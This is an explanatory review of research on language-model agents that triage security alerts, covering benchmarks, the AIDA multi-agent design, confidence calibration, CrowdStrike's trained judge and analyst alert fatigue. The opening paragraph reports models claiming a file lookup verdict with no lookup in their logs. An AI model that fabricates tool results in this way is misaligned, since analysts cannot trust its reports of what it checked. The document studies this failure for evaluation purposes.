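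Sometimes an agent skips the search and reports a result anyway. Elastic found this when it benchmarked models inside its own security product. It planted a synthetic intrusion in a live system and gave each model 21 requests, including one to look up a suspicious file on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. Some models gave a verdict on the file although their action logs contained no lookup. Elastic caps the score for such an answer at 6 out of 10, however plausible it sounds. This is a vendor's finding from one synthetic intrusion, and Elastic doesn't report how often it happened. It is consistent with the results of Jajodia and colleagues, who list fabricated answers among the three main causes of failure for o3-mini and two of the Llama models. Software can catch the simplest form of this failure by checking that every result the model cites has a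 matching tool call.

### ALERT-BENCH: five approaches, the same alerts

In ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, the agent starts with one alert and has to find the surrounding evidence itself. SIABench leaves out this part of triage. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and gave the agent five tools for fetching related alerts, searching for a user or an address, counting alerts over time, looking for unusual patterns, and identifying machines. The sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 benign.

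The team compared five ways of organising the work, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same tools. Each approach handled every alert once.

| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three tool calls, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict, then revises it | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Up to five tool calls, each chosen after the previous result | 116 (51.6%) |
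| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct are calculated from the paper's totals. The differences between the three middle rows are too small to rank them. Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did significantly better than each of the others.

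These errors are the reverse of those in AuditBench, where models usually erred by flagging harmless activity. Direct-Prompt missed 91 attack alerts, while its published scores imply that it wrongly escalated only one of the 1,022 benign alerts. The two benchmarks differ in models, logs and instructions, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most. The results do rule out a general claim that language models flag too much or too little.

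More computation did not help. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 tokens per alert, Self-Consistency 28,000 and CoVe 33,000. The approaches did miss different alerts, however. Only 26 attack alerts escaped all five. If a SOC ran all five and escalated whenever any of them did, it would catch 88% of the attack alerts, and its analysts would read 27% of all alerts. (The 27% is arithmetic.)

### Where the investigations went wrong

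Tsegai and colleagues recorded every search and result in the 6,235 investigations. The clearest pattern is that the models were much more likely to close an attack alert when their searches found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The equivalent rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt.

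An empty result shows only that nothing matched that query. The agent may have searched the wrong hour, misspelled a machine's name or looked for follow-up activity that a scan would never produce. In the spreadsheet case, a search for other laptops that contacted the same address would find nothing if the accounts clerk was the first victim.

The results on benign alerts can hide the problem. Investigations that found no records produced 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks, so 82% of those closures were correct. Since 82% of the whole sample was benign, these figures imply that closing an alert after only empty searches was no more likely to be right than closing one picked at random.

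Part of the link may come from the alerts themselves, since some attacks leave little for any investigator to find. A comparison of Direct-Prompt and ReAct suggests that searching matters too. Of the 120 attack alerts where both retrieved something, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often retrieved nothing. Still, 391 of the 602 missed attacks followed at least one successful search, so better searching alone would not prevent most of the misses.

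Self-review made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's changes, the model retrieved no new records, so it was reinterpreting text already in its input.

These totals combine false alarms and missed attacks, which have very different consequences. Self-Refine's review mostly created extra work, raising wrongly escalated alerts from 8 to 65, with a calculated net loss of only six attacks. CoVe's review was far more harmful because it reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. A SOC might tolerate the extra false alarms but would be unlikely to accept missing that many attacks.

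The agents also put no more work into closing an alert than into escalating it. The number of tool calls before the two decisions differed by at most 25%. Four of the five approaches made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one, whereas a cautious analyst would make more. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

### AIDA: separating the investigation from the review

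Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these three habits. It divides the work among four components. Three are calls to a language model, each with different instructions, and the fourth is ordinary code. All four share a ledger that they can add to but not rewrite.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five per round.
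2. The Executor, which is the ordinary code, checks and runs each request. It records whether the search found something, found nothing or failed, so that a broken query can't pass for an empty result.
3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the ledger, then points out any contradiction or missing evidence.
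5. The Judge weighs the proposal and the challenge against the evidence. It gives a final verdict or orders another round with a specific question, up to a limit of three rounds.

The standard for closing an alert is higher than for escalating it. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can close one only if it has positive evidence of a harmless explanation, or if the investigation is complete enough to justify closing.

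In one alert that the paper follows through the system, a user logged in to her mail account seven times in three minutes from an internal address. The Strategist proposed "true positive", reasoning that the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary objected that none of the logins had failed or come from an external address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

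On the 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts, a recall of 0.969. It missed 7, compared with 91 for the best of the five simpler approaches. It wrongly escalated 12 benign alerts, and its investigation load was 18.4%. AIDA took an average of 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert, or roughly $1,100 a day for a SOC with 10,000 daily alerts.

Based on the paper's figures, the argument between the agents does not seem to explain the improvement. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a benign alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. The Strategist had therefore already identified all 218 attacks before another agent challenged it, and the review stages only cut needless escalations from 43 to 12 (calculated from the reported reversals). With GPT-4.1, the Judge also never ordered a second round.

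A smaller experiment on 300 of the alerts supports this reading. The Strategist on its own had the same recall as the full system, 0.926, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. It raised five false alarms where the full system raised one, so its precision was 0.909 rather than 0.980. Removing the Judge and letting the Adversary decide increased false alarms from one to nine. The experiment was too small to show whether the Adversary improves the results when there is a Judge.

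So most of the gain in recall probably comes from how the Strategist searches and what its instructions contain. AIDA had an empty search in only 10 of the 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the simpler approaches. According to the Strategist's instructions, a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation, an empty result is a reason to try new search terms, and the alert itself may be the only evidence of a scan. The paper doesn't separate the effect of this wording from that of the Executor and the ledger. Improving instructions takes little work, so a SOC could try that before building a team of agents.

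### Testing the AIDA result

The attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH are much alike. According to the paper's breakdown by detection rule, 187 of the 225 come from a rule for web-server errors and 33 from a rule for repeated errors from the same source. Neither rule produced any benign alerts in the sample, so a filter that escalated everything from these two rules and closed the rest would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false alarms. That is two more than AIDA caught, with a slightly lower load. However, nobody could have chosen this filter without already knowing which alerts were attacks, and it would be useless on a busy public website, where harmless web errors are common.

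AIDA's headline recall mostly measures how well it detects web probing, which produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA caught 217 of those 220, but only one of the other five. It missed all three alerts from a scan of the network's services and one of the two from the attacker's use of `sudo`, a command that grants administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, and three of AIDA's seven misses were identical to benign alerts in the logs. But an attacker with administrator rights is far more dangerous than one who is probing a website, and the benchmark has only two alerts from that stage.

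The instructions may also suit this attack unusually well. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the roles on 170 other alerts from the same four days. They kept these out of the test, but they came from the same network and the same attack. A prompt that treats a scan as suspicious without supporting evidence will do well when nearly all the attack alerts are scans.

A second scenario is better evidence that the system can handle something new. With the same instructions, AIDA processed 337 alerts from a different recording, whose attack included password cracking, remote commands and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. With so few attacks, the true recall could plausibly be between about 76% and 99% (a 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts). AIDA missed the remaining alert in a familiar way. The Strategist searched for a web address that occurred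 only once in a long scan and found nothing but the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had no other evidence and accepted its conclusion.

AIDA's precision also depends on how common attacks are. Attacks make up 18% of the main sample, and 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated came from attacks. If attacks made up 1% and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, 10,000 alerts would include 100 from attacks. AIDA would catch 97 of them and wrongly escalate about 116 benign alerts, so its precision would fall to about 45% (97 of 213). Analysts would probably still be happy with that, because they would read about 213 alerts instead of 10,000.

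It is harder to say whether the error rates would stay the same. Three detection rules account for 981 of the 1,022 benign alerts, and the largest group is successful mail logins. The recordings contain few of the oddities of a real network, such as undocumented scanners. To classify the alerts these cause, an agent needs knowledge that may not be in any log. Both scenarios come from one family of datasets, and Eilertsen and colleagues used an earlier release from the same family, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from separate networks.

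### Which models the studies tested

| Test | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 |
| Fixed workflow | GPT-5 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B, Gemma 3 27B | March 2024 to August 2025 |
| SIABench | 11 models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2024 to September 2025 |
| ALERT-BENCH, five approaches | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 |
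| AIDA | GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 9B | 2024 to 2026 |

The miss rates of 40% to 70% all come from GPT-4.1, which was 18 months old when the paper appeared. Newer models would probably do better. In SIABench, the average share of questions answered rose from 58% with GPT-4o to 81% with GPT-5. Jajodia and colleagues also found that explicitly instructing a model to reason before acting helped the older models a great deal but made little difference to GPT-5. Elaborate structures like AIDA might also add less to a stronger model.

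Elastic's published scores show a similar pattern. The company scores GPT-4.1 at 5 out of 10 for alert analysis, and advises against using a model with that score for the task. It scores GPT-5.2 at 8 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 9. These are a vendor's internal results, and each is based on three requests about one synthetic intrusion.

Newer or larger models aren't reliably better at triage. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on the 300-alert sample with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, catching 50 of 54 attack alerts with one false alarm. GPT-OSS 120B, more than ten times its size, missed 39% of the attack alerts. Gemma 4 31B caught all of them, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were benign. Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54. The instructions, tools and alerts were the same each time, so a SOC can't assume that its measured miss rate will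 stay the same if it changes models.

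## When a model's confidence can be trusted

A SOC can use a classifier that is sometimes wrong if its analysts know which verdicts to doubt. The software can then close the clear cases and leave the rest to analysts. CrowdStrike's triage product, for example, attaches a confidence score to each verdict, and customers decide how to handle verdicts at each confidence level. The score only helps if it matches how often verdicts with that score are right.

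### Confidence, accuracy and tone

A model's confidence in a verdict is a number that should equal the probability that the verdict is right. Calibration is how closely these numbers match the results. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, regardless of confidence.

A fairly accurate model can be badly overconfident or underconfident. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested ordinary language models alongside decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of free text. Gemma, a language model, averaged 98% confidence but was right 79% of the time. Clef, a decision model, averaged 66% confidence and was right 76% of the time. A SOC that took these confidence scores literally would trust Gemma too much and give analysts work that Clef had already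 done correctly.

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. But a low ECE isn't enough for triage. Suppose a model classifies 82% of alerts correctly and gives every verdict a confidence of 82%. Its ECE is zero, but an analyst can't use the scores to choose which verdicts to check.

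*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A SOC needs a high AUROC to find the doubtful verdicts, and good calibration to know how many errors to expect above a given confidence score.

A model can sound confident and give emphatic reasons for a verdict to which it assigns only a middling probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates token probabilities, confidence stated in words, and behaviour such as hedging, and notes that a model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly calibrated on another. In AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues instruct the Judge to base its confidence on the evidence, "not how persuasive the arguments were", and to reserve scores of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence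 directly supports. These instructions define what the scores should mean, but only comparing the Judge's verdicts and scores with known answers can show whether the scores have that meaning in practice.

### Deciding only the clear cases

In selective classification, a system gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) applies this to security alerts, where the system either names the attack technique or defers to an analyst.

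Coverage is the share of alerts that the system decides, and the selective error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong. A higher confidence threshold normally lowers both. In an invented example, a system with a threshold of 0.90 closes 600 of 1,000 alerts, 24 of them wrongly (4%). At 0.99 it closes 300, 3 of them wrongly (1%), and analysts have 300 more alerts to read. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

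A confidence threshold only works if wrong verdicts tend to have lower scores. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A language model read each alert with up to 25 related events, and the system closed the alert if the model returned "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. This dismissed 90% of the false positives, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks the model was shown.

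Canale then allowed an alert to be closed only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and an earlier stage had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. This recovered about a third of the lost attacks. The rest were still lost, so the model must have called them benign with a confidence of at least 0.9. The attacks were simulated, but the result shows that a high threshold gives little protection when the model is confidently wrong.

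### Where the score comes from

A model's label probabilities provide a confidence score with no extra computation, but the model's provider has to expose them. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so when the output is a single label, software can read the probabilities of "malicious" and "benign" and divide either one by their sum. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence in "malicious" is 0.75.

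A SOC can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number next to its verdict. This works with any model, but the number may be a poor guide to whether the verdict is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

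Earlier comparisons disagreed on whether a model's stated confidence or the probability it assigns to its answer better indicates that the answer is correct, and Kim and Kang found one reason. Using five open models' answers to general-knowledge questions, they kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its probability. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. The answer's probability scored 0.57 when the answer followed only the question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that produced it. Because the prompt can change which measure performs better, a SOC should compare them using the prompt it will run.

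A third approach is to run the same alert several times and measure how often the verdicts agree. This costs several times as much, and because it only measures consistency, it misses mistakes the model makes every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined agreement with stated confidence by taking the majority answer, usually from four runs, and averaging the confidence stated in the runs that gave it. The ECE was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training cut these to 9.7 and 18.2, so the calibration error was still nearly twice as large on unfamiliar questions.

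Finally, a SOC can train a second model to judge the first. The judge reads the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and estimates whether the verdict is right. This requires many alerts with known answers, which few organisations have.

### The CrowdStrike study

CrowdStrike has many alerts labelled by analysts because it runs a large security operations centre (SOC) for its customers. In July 2026 its researchers published the most detailed test so far of a trained judge for alert triage. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) used alerts from Windows computers, which the company calls detections, that analysts had labelled malicious or benign. Eight weeks of data supplied 388,336 detections for training, the next two weeks supplied 59,162 for validation (choosing settings and thresholds), and the following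 week supplied 42,686 for testing.

Each record lists the program that triggered the detection, the two programs above it in the chain that started it, and how common the file is. It also includes the detection rule's past precision and, for some detections, a note from CrowdStrike's threat hunters, so the model has some human judgement to draw on. The paper doesn't give separate results for detections without a note, which would be a better guide for a SOC without threat hunters.

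The researchers trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, an open model from Nvidia, in four stages:

1. **Prompt optimisation.** A program generated and tested many versions of the instructions. The hand-written prompt had an accuracy of 62.0% on validation data, and the chosen one 72.0%.
2. **Self-training.** The model produced reasoning for training detections, with more attempts at the hard ones, and then trained on the reasoning that led to the analysts' label. Where it got the label wrong, the researchers supplied the right one and asked for an explanation. They kept an explanation only if another model rated it as genuine analysis. Accuracy rose to 81.7%.
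3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model made 16 attempts at each detection and earned a reward of 1 for the right label in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Training made rewarded outputs more likely. Accuracy on samples of the validation data reached 87.7%.
4. **Confidence calibration.** A second copy of Nemotron learned to read a detection, the first model's reasoning and its label, and to output "correct" or "incorrect". The confidence score comes from the probabilities of those two words.

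An unrestricted version of the first stage reached 87.5% accuracy on validation data, almost as high as the fully trained classifier's. But it used rigid rules, such as calling a file benign if its prevalence score was 70 or more. The researchers rejected it because its reasoning was no use to analysts and its rules would have made confidence harder to estimate. Much of the later training therefore improved the reasoning and made the confidence score usable, rather than raising accuracy.

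The fourth stage is necessary because once the model has written out its reasoning, the label's probability no longer indicates whether the verdict is correct. If the reasoning ends with "so this detection is malicious", the next token is almost certain to be "malicious", however poor the reasoning was. The probability then measures how well the label fits the preceding sentence, so it is close to 100% whether the verdict is right or wrong.

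The training method may add to the problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that rewarding only right answers encourages overconfident guessing, and proposes a reward that also scores the model's stated confidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied GRPO, the reinforcement learning method CrowdStrike used, on tasks with uncertain outcomes. It traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales rewards by their spread within each group of attempts. Khanna and colleagues don't say whether their version includes this step. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are generally overconfident and become more so the longer they reason.

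Checking whether repeated runs agree would also have missed some errors. After self-training, the classifier was wrong in all eight attempts on 5.4% of a validation sample. With only two possible labels, eight wrong verdicts are normally identical, so a confidence score based on agreement would have been at its highest for these errors.

### From 98% to 90.8%

CrowdStrike's analysts said they would be comfortable with automatic closing if 98% of the closed detections were benign. Khanna and colleagues used validation data to find the lowest confidence threshold that kept benign verdicts 98% correct. They did the same for malicious verdicts at 99%, the level at which analysts would let the system prioritise detections. They then applied both thresholds unchanged to the test week.

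The classifier was 82.6% accurate on the test data, and 64.8% of benign detections were eligible for automatic closing. With an untrained judge, the same Nemotron model without the fourth stage, none were eligible. The judge's scores clustered around 0.73 whether its verdict was right or wrong, so no threshold could select a group of detections that was 98% benign.

The table compares the system with a simpler baseline, the same Nemotron model trained to output only a label. The baseline uses the label's probability as its confidence. Precision is the share of closed detections that analysts had labelled benign, and recall is the share of benign detections that the system would close. The medium threshold had a precision target of 95%.

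| System | Threshold | Validation: precision / recall | Test: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only baseline | High | 98.9% / 7.2% | 98.3% / 21.8% |
| Label-only baseline | Medium | 95.7% / 85.1% | 89.2% / 75.6% |
| Reasoning and trained judge | High | 98.0% / 80.0% | 90.8% / 64.8% |
| Reasoning and trained judge | Medium | 95.0% / 84.4% | 87.2% / 74.0% |

At 98% precision, analysts would have labelled 20 of every 1,000 closed detections malicious. In the test week, they had labelled about 92 of every 1,000 malicious. Not all of these would be break-ins, since the label also covers unwanted programs that do something dangerous, but the error rate was still more than four times what the analysts had said they could accept.

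The paper doesn't report how many malicious detections the system would have closed, but its other results allow an estimate. Scores on a 1,000-detection sample of the test data imply that analysts had labelled about 61% of the sample malicious. If the whole test week had the same mix, the system would have closed about 1,100 of the week's malicious detections, or 4%. At 98% precision and the same recall, it would have closed less than 1% of them.

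If only 1% of the detections in a queue were malicious, then at the same error rates more than 99.9% of the detections the system closed would be benign, but it would still close 4% of the attacks.

The paper's headline gain also compares results at different levels of precision. Benign recall rose by 43.0 percentage points, from 21.8% to 64.8%, but precision fell from 98.3% for the baseline to 90.8% for the new system. The baseline's medium threshold is a closer match. At that threshold, its recall was 75.6%, nearly 11 points higher than the new system's, and its precision was 89.2%, 1.6 points lower.

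On validation data, the trained judge closed 80.0% of benign detections at 98.0% precision, while the baseline closed 7.2% at 98.9%. So the judge can find many more safe closures when the data resemble those used to set its threshold. The paper doesn't compare the two systems' recall at the same precision in the test week, so it's unclear how much of this advantage remained.

The gain on malicious verdicts is better supported. The new system prioritised 53.0% of malicious detections at 98.9% precision, while the baseline prioritised 34.7% at 98.3%. At its medium threshold, the baseline still prioritised only 45.7%, with 98.1% precision. A SOC could therefore use the judge with some confidence to move attacks up the queue, but would have much less reason to let it close alerts.

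Some of the fall in benign precision may come from the researchers using the same two weeks of validation data to choose both the version of the judge and its threshold, which tends to inflate the validation scores. But the detections also seem to have changed. The baseline's recall at a fixed threshold tripled between the two periods, and the new classifier's accuracy was 4.4 points lower on the test data. The test week came directly after the validation weeks, so the threshold was already unreliable in its first week of use.

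CrowdStrike's marketing uses other measures. In a March 2026 press release, CrowdStrike claimed "more than 3x higher triage accuracy", but according to a footnote, the figure compares the volume of benign verdicts at high confidence. This measures coverage, which could triple even if accuracy fell. On its product page, CrowdStrike claims over 98% accuracy against its own analysts' decisions but doesn't describe the sample. The research system's 82.6% doesn't disprove this claim, because the product may differ from that system, but the claim leaves the same questions open as Stellar Cyber's 99.7%.

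### General models on the same detections

Khanna and colleagues also tested five models that had no training on CrowdStrike's data, using 1,000 of the test detections.

| Model | Accuracy | Malicious detections labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 47.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 50.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 62.1% | 50.3% |
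| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.8% | 31.4% |

A program that labelled everything malicious would have scored about 61% on this sample. The Claude models mostly erred by labelling attacks benign. When Opus 4.6 labelled a detection malicious, it was right 96% of the time, but it missed more than half of the malicious detections.

The models in these results worked from the record alone, with no tools to look up a file or search for related activity. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent that investigated each alert found 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, although on different data. The newest models in the table date from early 2026, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones. The trained classifier had also learned from hundreds of thousands of examples what this SOC counts as malicious, which the general models had to guess. The comparison is good evidence for training on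 local labels, but it doesn't show how well a current model would do with access to the logs.

### Why thresholds go out of date

The base-rate argument also applies to a single confidence score, because the score depends on the mix of alerts used to calibrate it. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), which tested fast classifiers on web requests, gives the example of a model calibrated on equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests. If that model assigns a request a 90% probability of being an attack, but one request in a thousand is an attack, the true probability is only about 0.9%.

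Harmless activity also differs from place to place. Jev, a commercial decision model, scored at least 96% of the attacks in each of the study's seven families above 0.5, but it also scored 91.8% of the harmless requests in an older, synthetic dataset above 0.5. A SOC that chose 0.5 as its threshold based on the attack scores would escalate nearly all traffic similar to that dataset.

Some vendors advertise their decision models' probabilities as calibrated, which makes these models a useful test of whether calibration carries over to new tasks. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) tested such models on six datasets and concluded that each task needs its own validation. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) examined Laya, an open decision model, on synthetic workflows that included security containment. The study fixed its analysis plan and error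 target before using the test data. Even after recalibration, the system missed the target on both parts of the test, and the decisions it accepted included high-confidence security errors.

### Recalibration and fresh samples

Recalibration means refitting the scores or the threshold to recent alerts with known answers. Khanna and colleagues recommend doing this periodically, but they didn't test whether it would restore 98% precision or how many detections the system could still close afterwards.

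Another option is to include analysts' recent decisions in the classifier's input. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that does this without a language model. Its inputs include how analysts have recently treated alerts of the same type or about the same user or machine, along with longer-term trends. If an address becomes suspicious, the scores of related alerts can rise without retraining. The system closes alerts that score below a threshold. Over six months it handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

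This trial was much longer than CrowdStrike's single test week, but AACT predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation, so its error rate measures agreement with analysts. Analysts also don't normally review the alerts that the system closes, so as it closes more alerts of some type, it has fewer new human decisions about that type to learn from.

Recalibration has the same weakness if analysts label only the alerts that reach them, because those labels never include wrongly closed alerts. The SOC therefore also needs labels from a blind random sample of closures. In CrowdStrike's case, a single weekly sample of 200 closures would probably have exposed the problem, because the expected number of errors is about 4 at 98% precision and 18 at 90.8%.

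Where attacks are rare, the team would also need staged attacks, which cover only what somebody thought to stage. To test how a model handles unfamiliar attacks, Kisielewicz and colleagues trained and calibrated a small language model, ModernBERT, on all but one family of web attacks. When they left out path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file path to reach files outside the website's folder, the model gave between 37% and 60% of those attacks less than a 5% probability of being an attack, depending on the training run. Other calibration methods didn't fix this. A check on familiar attacks would not have revealed the problem, because each of those runs escalated at least 98.4% of the attacks from families it had trained on.

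## Alert fatigue and whether automation relieves it

Software that closes alerts saves the time analysts would have spent on them. Vendors and researchers often also promise that analysts who see fewer harmless alerts will judge the rest more accurately. That would follow if harmless alerts wear analysts down. There is some evidence that they do, but most of it comes from volunteers in short experiments or from analysts' own impressions.

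### Fatigue, volume, backlog and burnout

Alert fatigue is a decline in an analyst's attention or accuracy after many unproductive alerts. In the spreadsheet example, an analyst who has already closed forty harmless PowerShell alerts that week may close the next one after reading only its title, instead of finding out where the file came from as a fresh analyst would.

People often measure alert volume, backlog or burnout instead of alert fatigue because they are easier to track. Volume is the number of alerts that arrive, backlog is the number still waiting for an analyst, and burnout is exhaustion with the job. All of these can occur without alert fatigue. A team that receives 1,000 alerts a day and carefully investigates 300 has a growing backlog, but its verdicts on those 300 may be excellent. Capita's understaffed SOC took more than two days to act on a high-priority alert, so it had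 a backlog problem whether or not its analysts were fatigued.

Researchers also use "alert fatigue" to describe different problems. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a review of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) define it with three quantities: the share of alerts that get no decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. A SOC has alert fatigue if any of these exceeds a limit it sets. By that definition, a SOC with too few staff to decide on enough of its alerts has alert fatigue even if its analysts are not tired. Only the drop in accuracy matches the narrower meaning used here, and the review's evidence for it comes from analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports.

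Industry surveys mostly count open alerts or collect opinions. In a 2022 survey reported by Security Magazine, 79% of respondents had more than 500 cloud security alerts open every day, and 62% said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained* cites one survey in which 73% of security teams named false positives as their main detection challenge, and another that classed 46% of all alerts as false positives. Vectra, which sells threat detection software, also ran its own survey of several hundred professionals. According to Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*, they complained that false positives cause burnout and let real threats through. They may well be right, but none of these figures measures how accurately anyone judged an alert.

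### What analysts told researchers

The best-known academic source is *99% False Positives*, a peer-reviewed 2022 study by Alahmadi and colleagues. Its title comes from one lead analyst, who said in an interview, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The figure is not a measurement, and it doesn't indicate how often the tools malfunction, because practitioners mostly used "false positives" to mean benign triggers, which are correct alerts about legitimate activity. Estimates in the accompanying survey varied widely. One respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

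Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, mostly in the UK. Of those surveyed, 12 agreed that most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and 4 disagreed. The researchers concluded that checking alarms is tedious work that can lead to burnout and desensitisation. They didn't test anyone's accuracy, so this is evidence of how the work feels. The findings also describe an earlier generation of tools, since only two survey respondents used any based on machine learning.

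The interviews suggest that the number of alarms isn't the only cause. One incident responder said he had little respect for alarms from products that didn't explain why they had fired. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks said they passed on too many alarms because they feared looking incompetent or paying a fine if they missed something. A SOC that looks only for carelessly closed alarms would miss this other response to the same pressure.

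An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners didn't consider false positives a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to explain the contradiction. Differing definitions may account for some of it, because an analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alarms will report far fewer false positives than one who doesn't.

### What happens to accuracy in experiments

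Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, varied the share of false alarms. Volunteers at a US university played junior analysts and judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where one user logs in from two distant cities within a few hours. Half the alerts were false alarms for 25 of the volunteers, compared with 86% for the other 26.

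| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time to finish, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The base-rate effect again explains most of the drop from 80% to 33%. Judging by the mean scores, the volunteers who saw more false alarms wrongly escalated about 23% of them, compared with about 28% in the other group. They were no worse at recognising false alarms, but they had many more to judge. The difference in true alarms caught was not statistically significant, but with only seven true alarms per person in the 86% group, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

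Volunteers who saw more false alarms also took 40% longer to review the same number of alerts, a result that is harder to dismiss. They may have seen too few real attacks to learn what one looked like. Both groups made decisions faster as the session went on, which could mean they were learning or getting tired. The session lasted less than an hour, so it can't show the effects of a year of night shifts.

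*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tests whether people miss more matches the longer they watch. At a US Air Force base, 24 volunteers watched a scrolling list of network addresses for 40 minutes and pressed a key whenever the newest entry matched an earlier one on the screen. The researchers varied how fast the list moved and how common the matches were. The volunteers caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last.

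| Speed of the list | Matches in 20% of updates | Matches in 5% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% caught | 89% caught |
| 16 updates a minute | 77% caught | 56% caught |

Rare matches were harder to catch only when the list moved quickly. This pattern narrowly missed statistical significance, and each experimental condition had only six people. If the pattern is real, slowing the flow of alerts could help analysts even if attacks stay rare. However, the task was much simpler than triage, since volunteers had three seconds to react and did not have to investigate anything.

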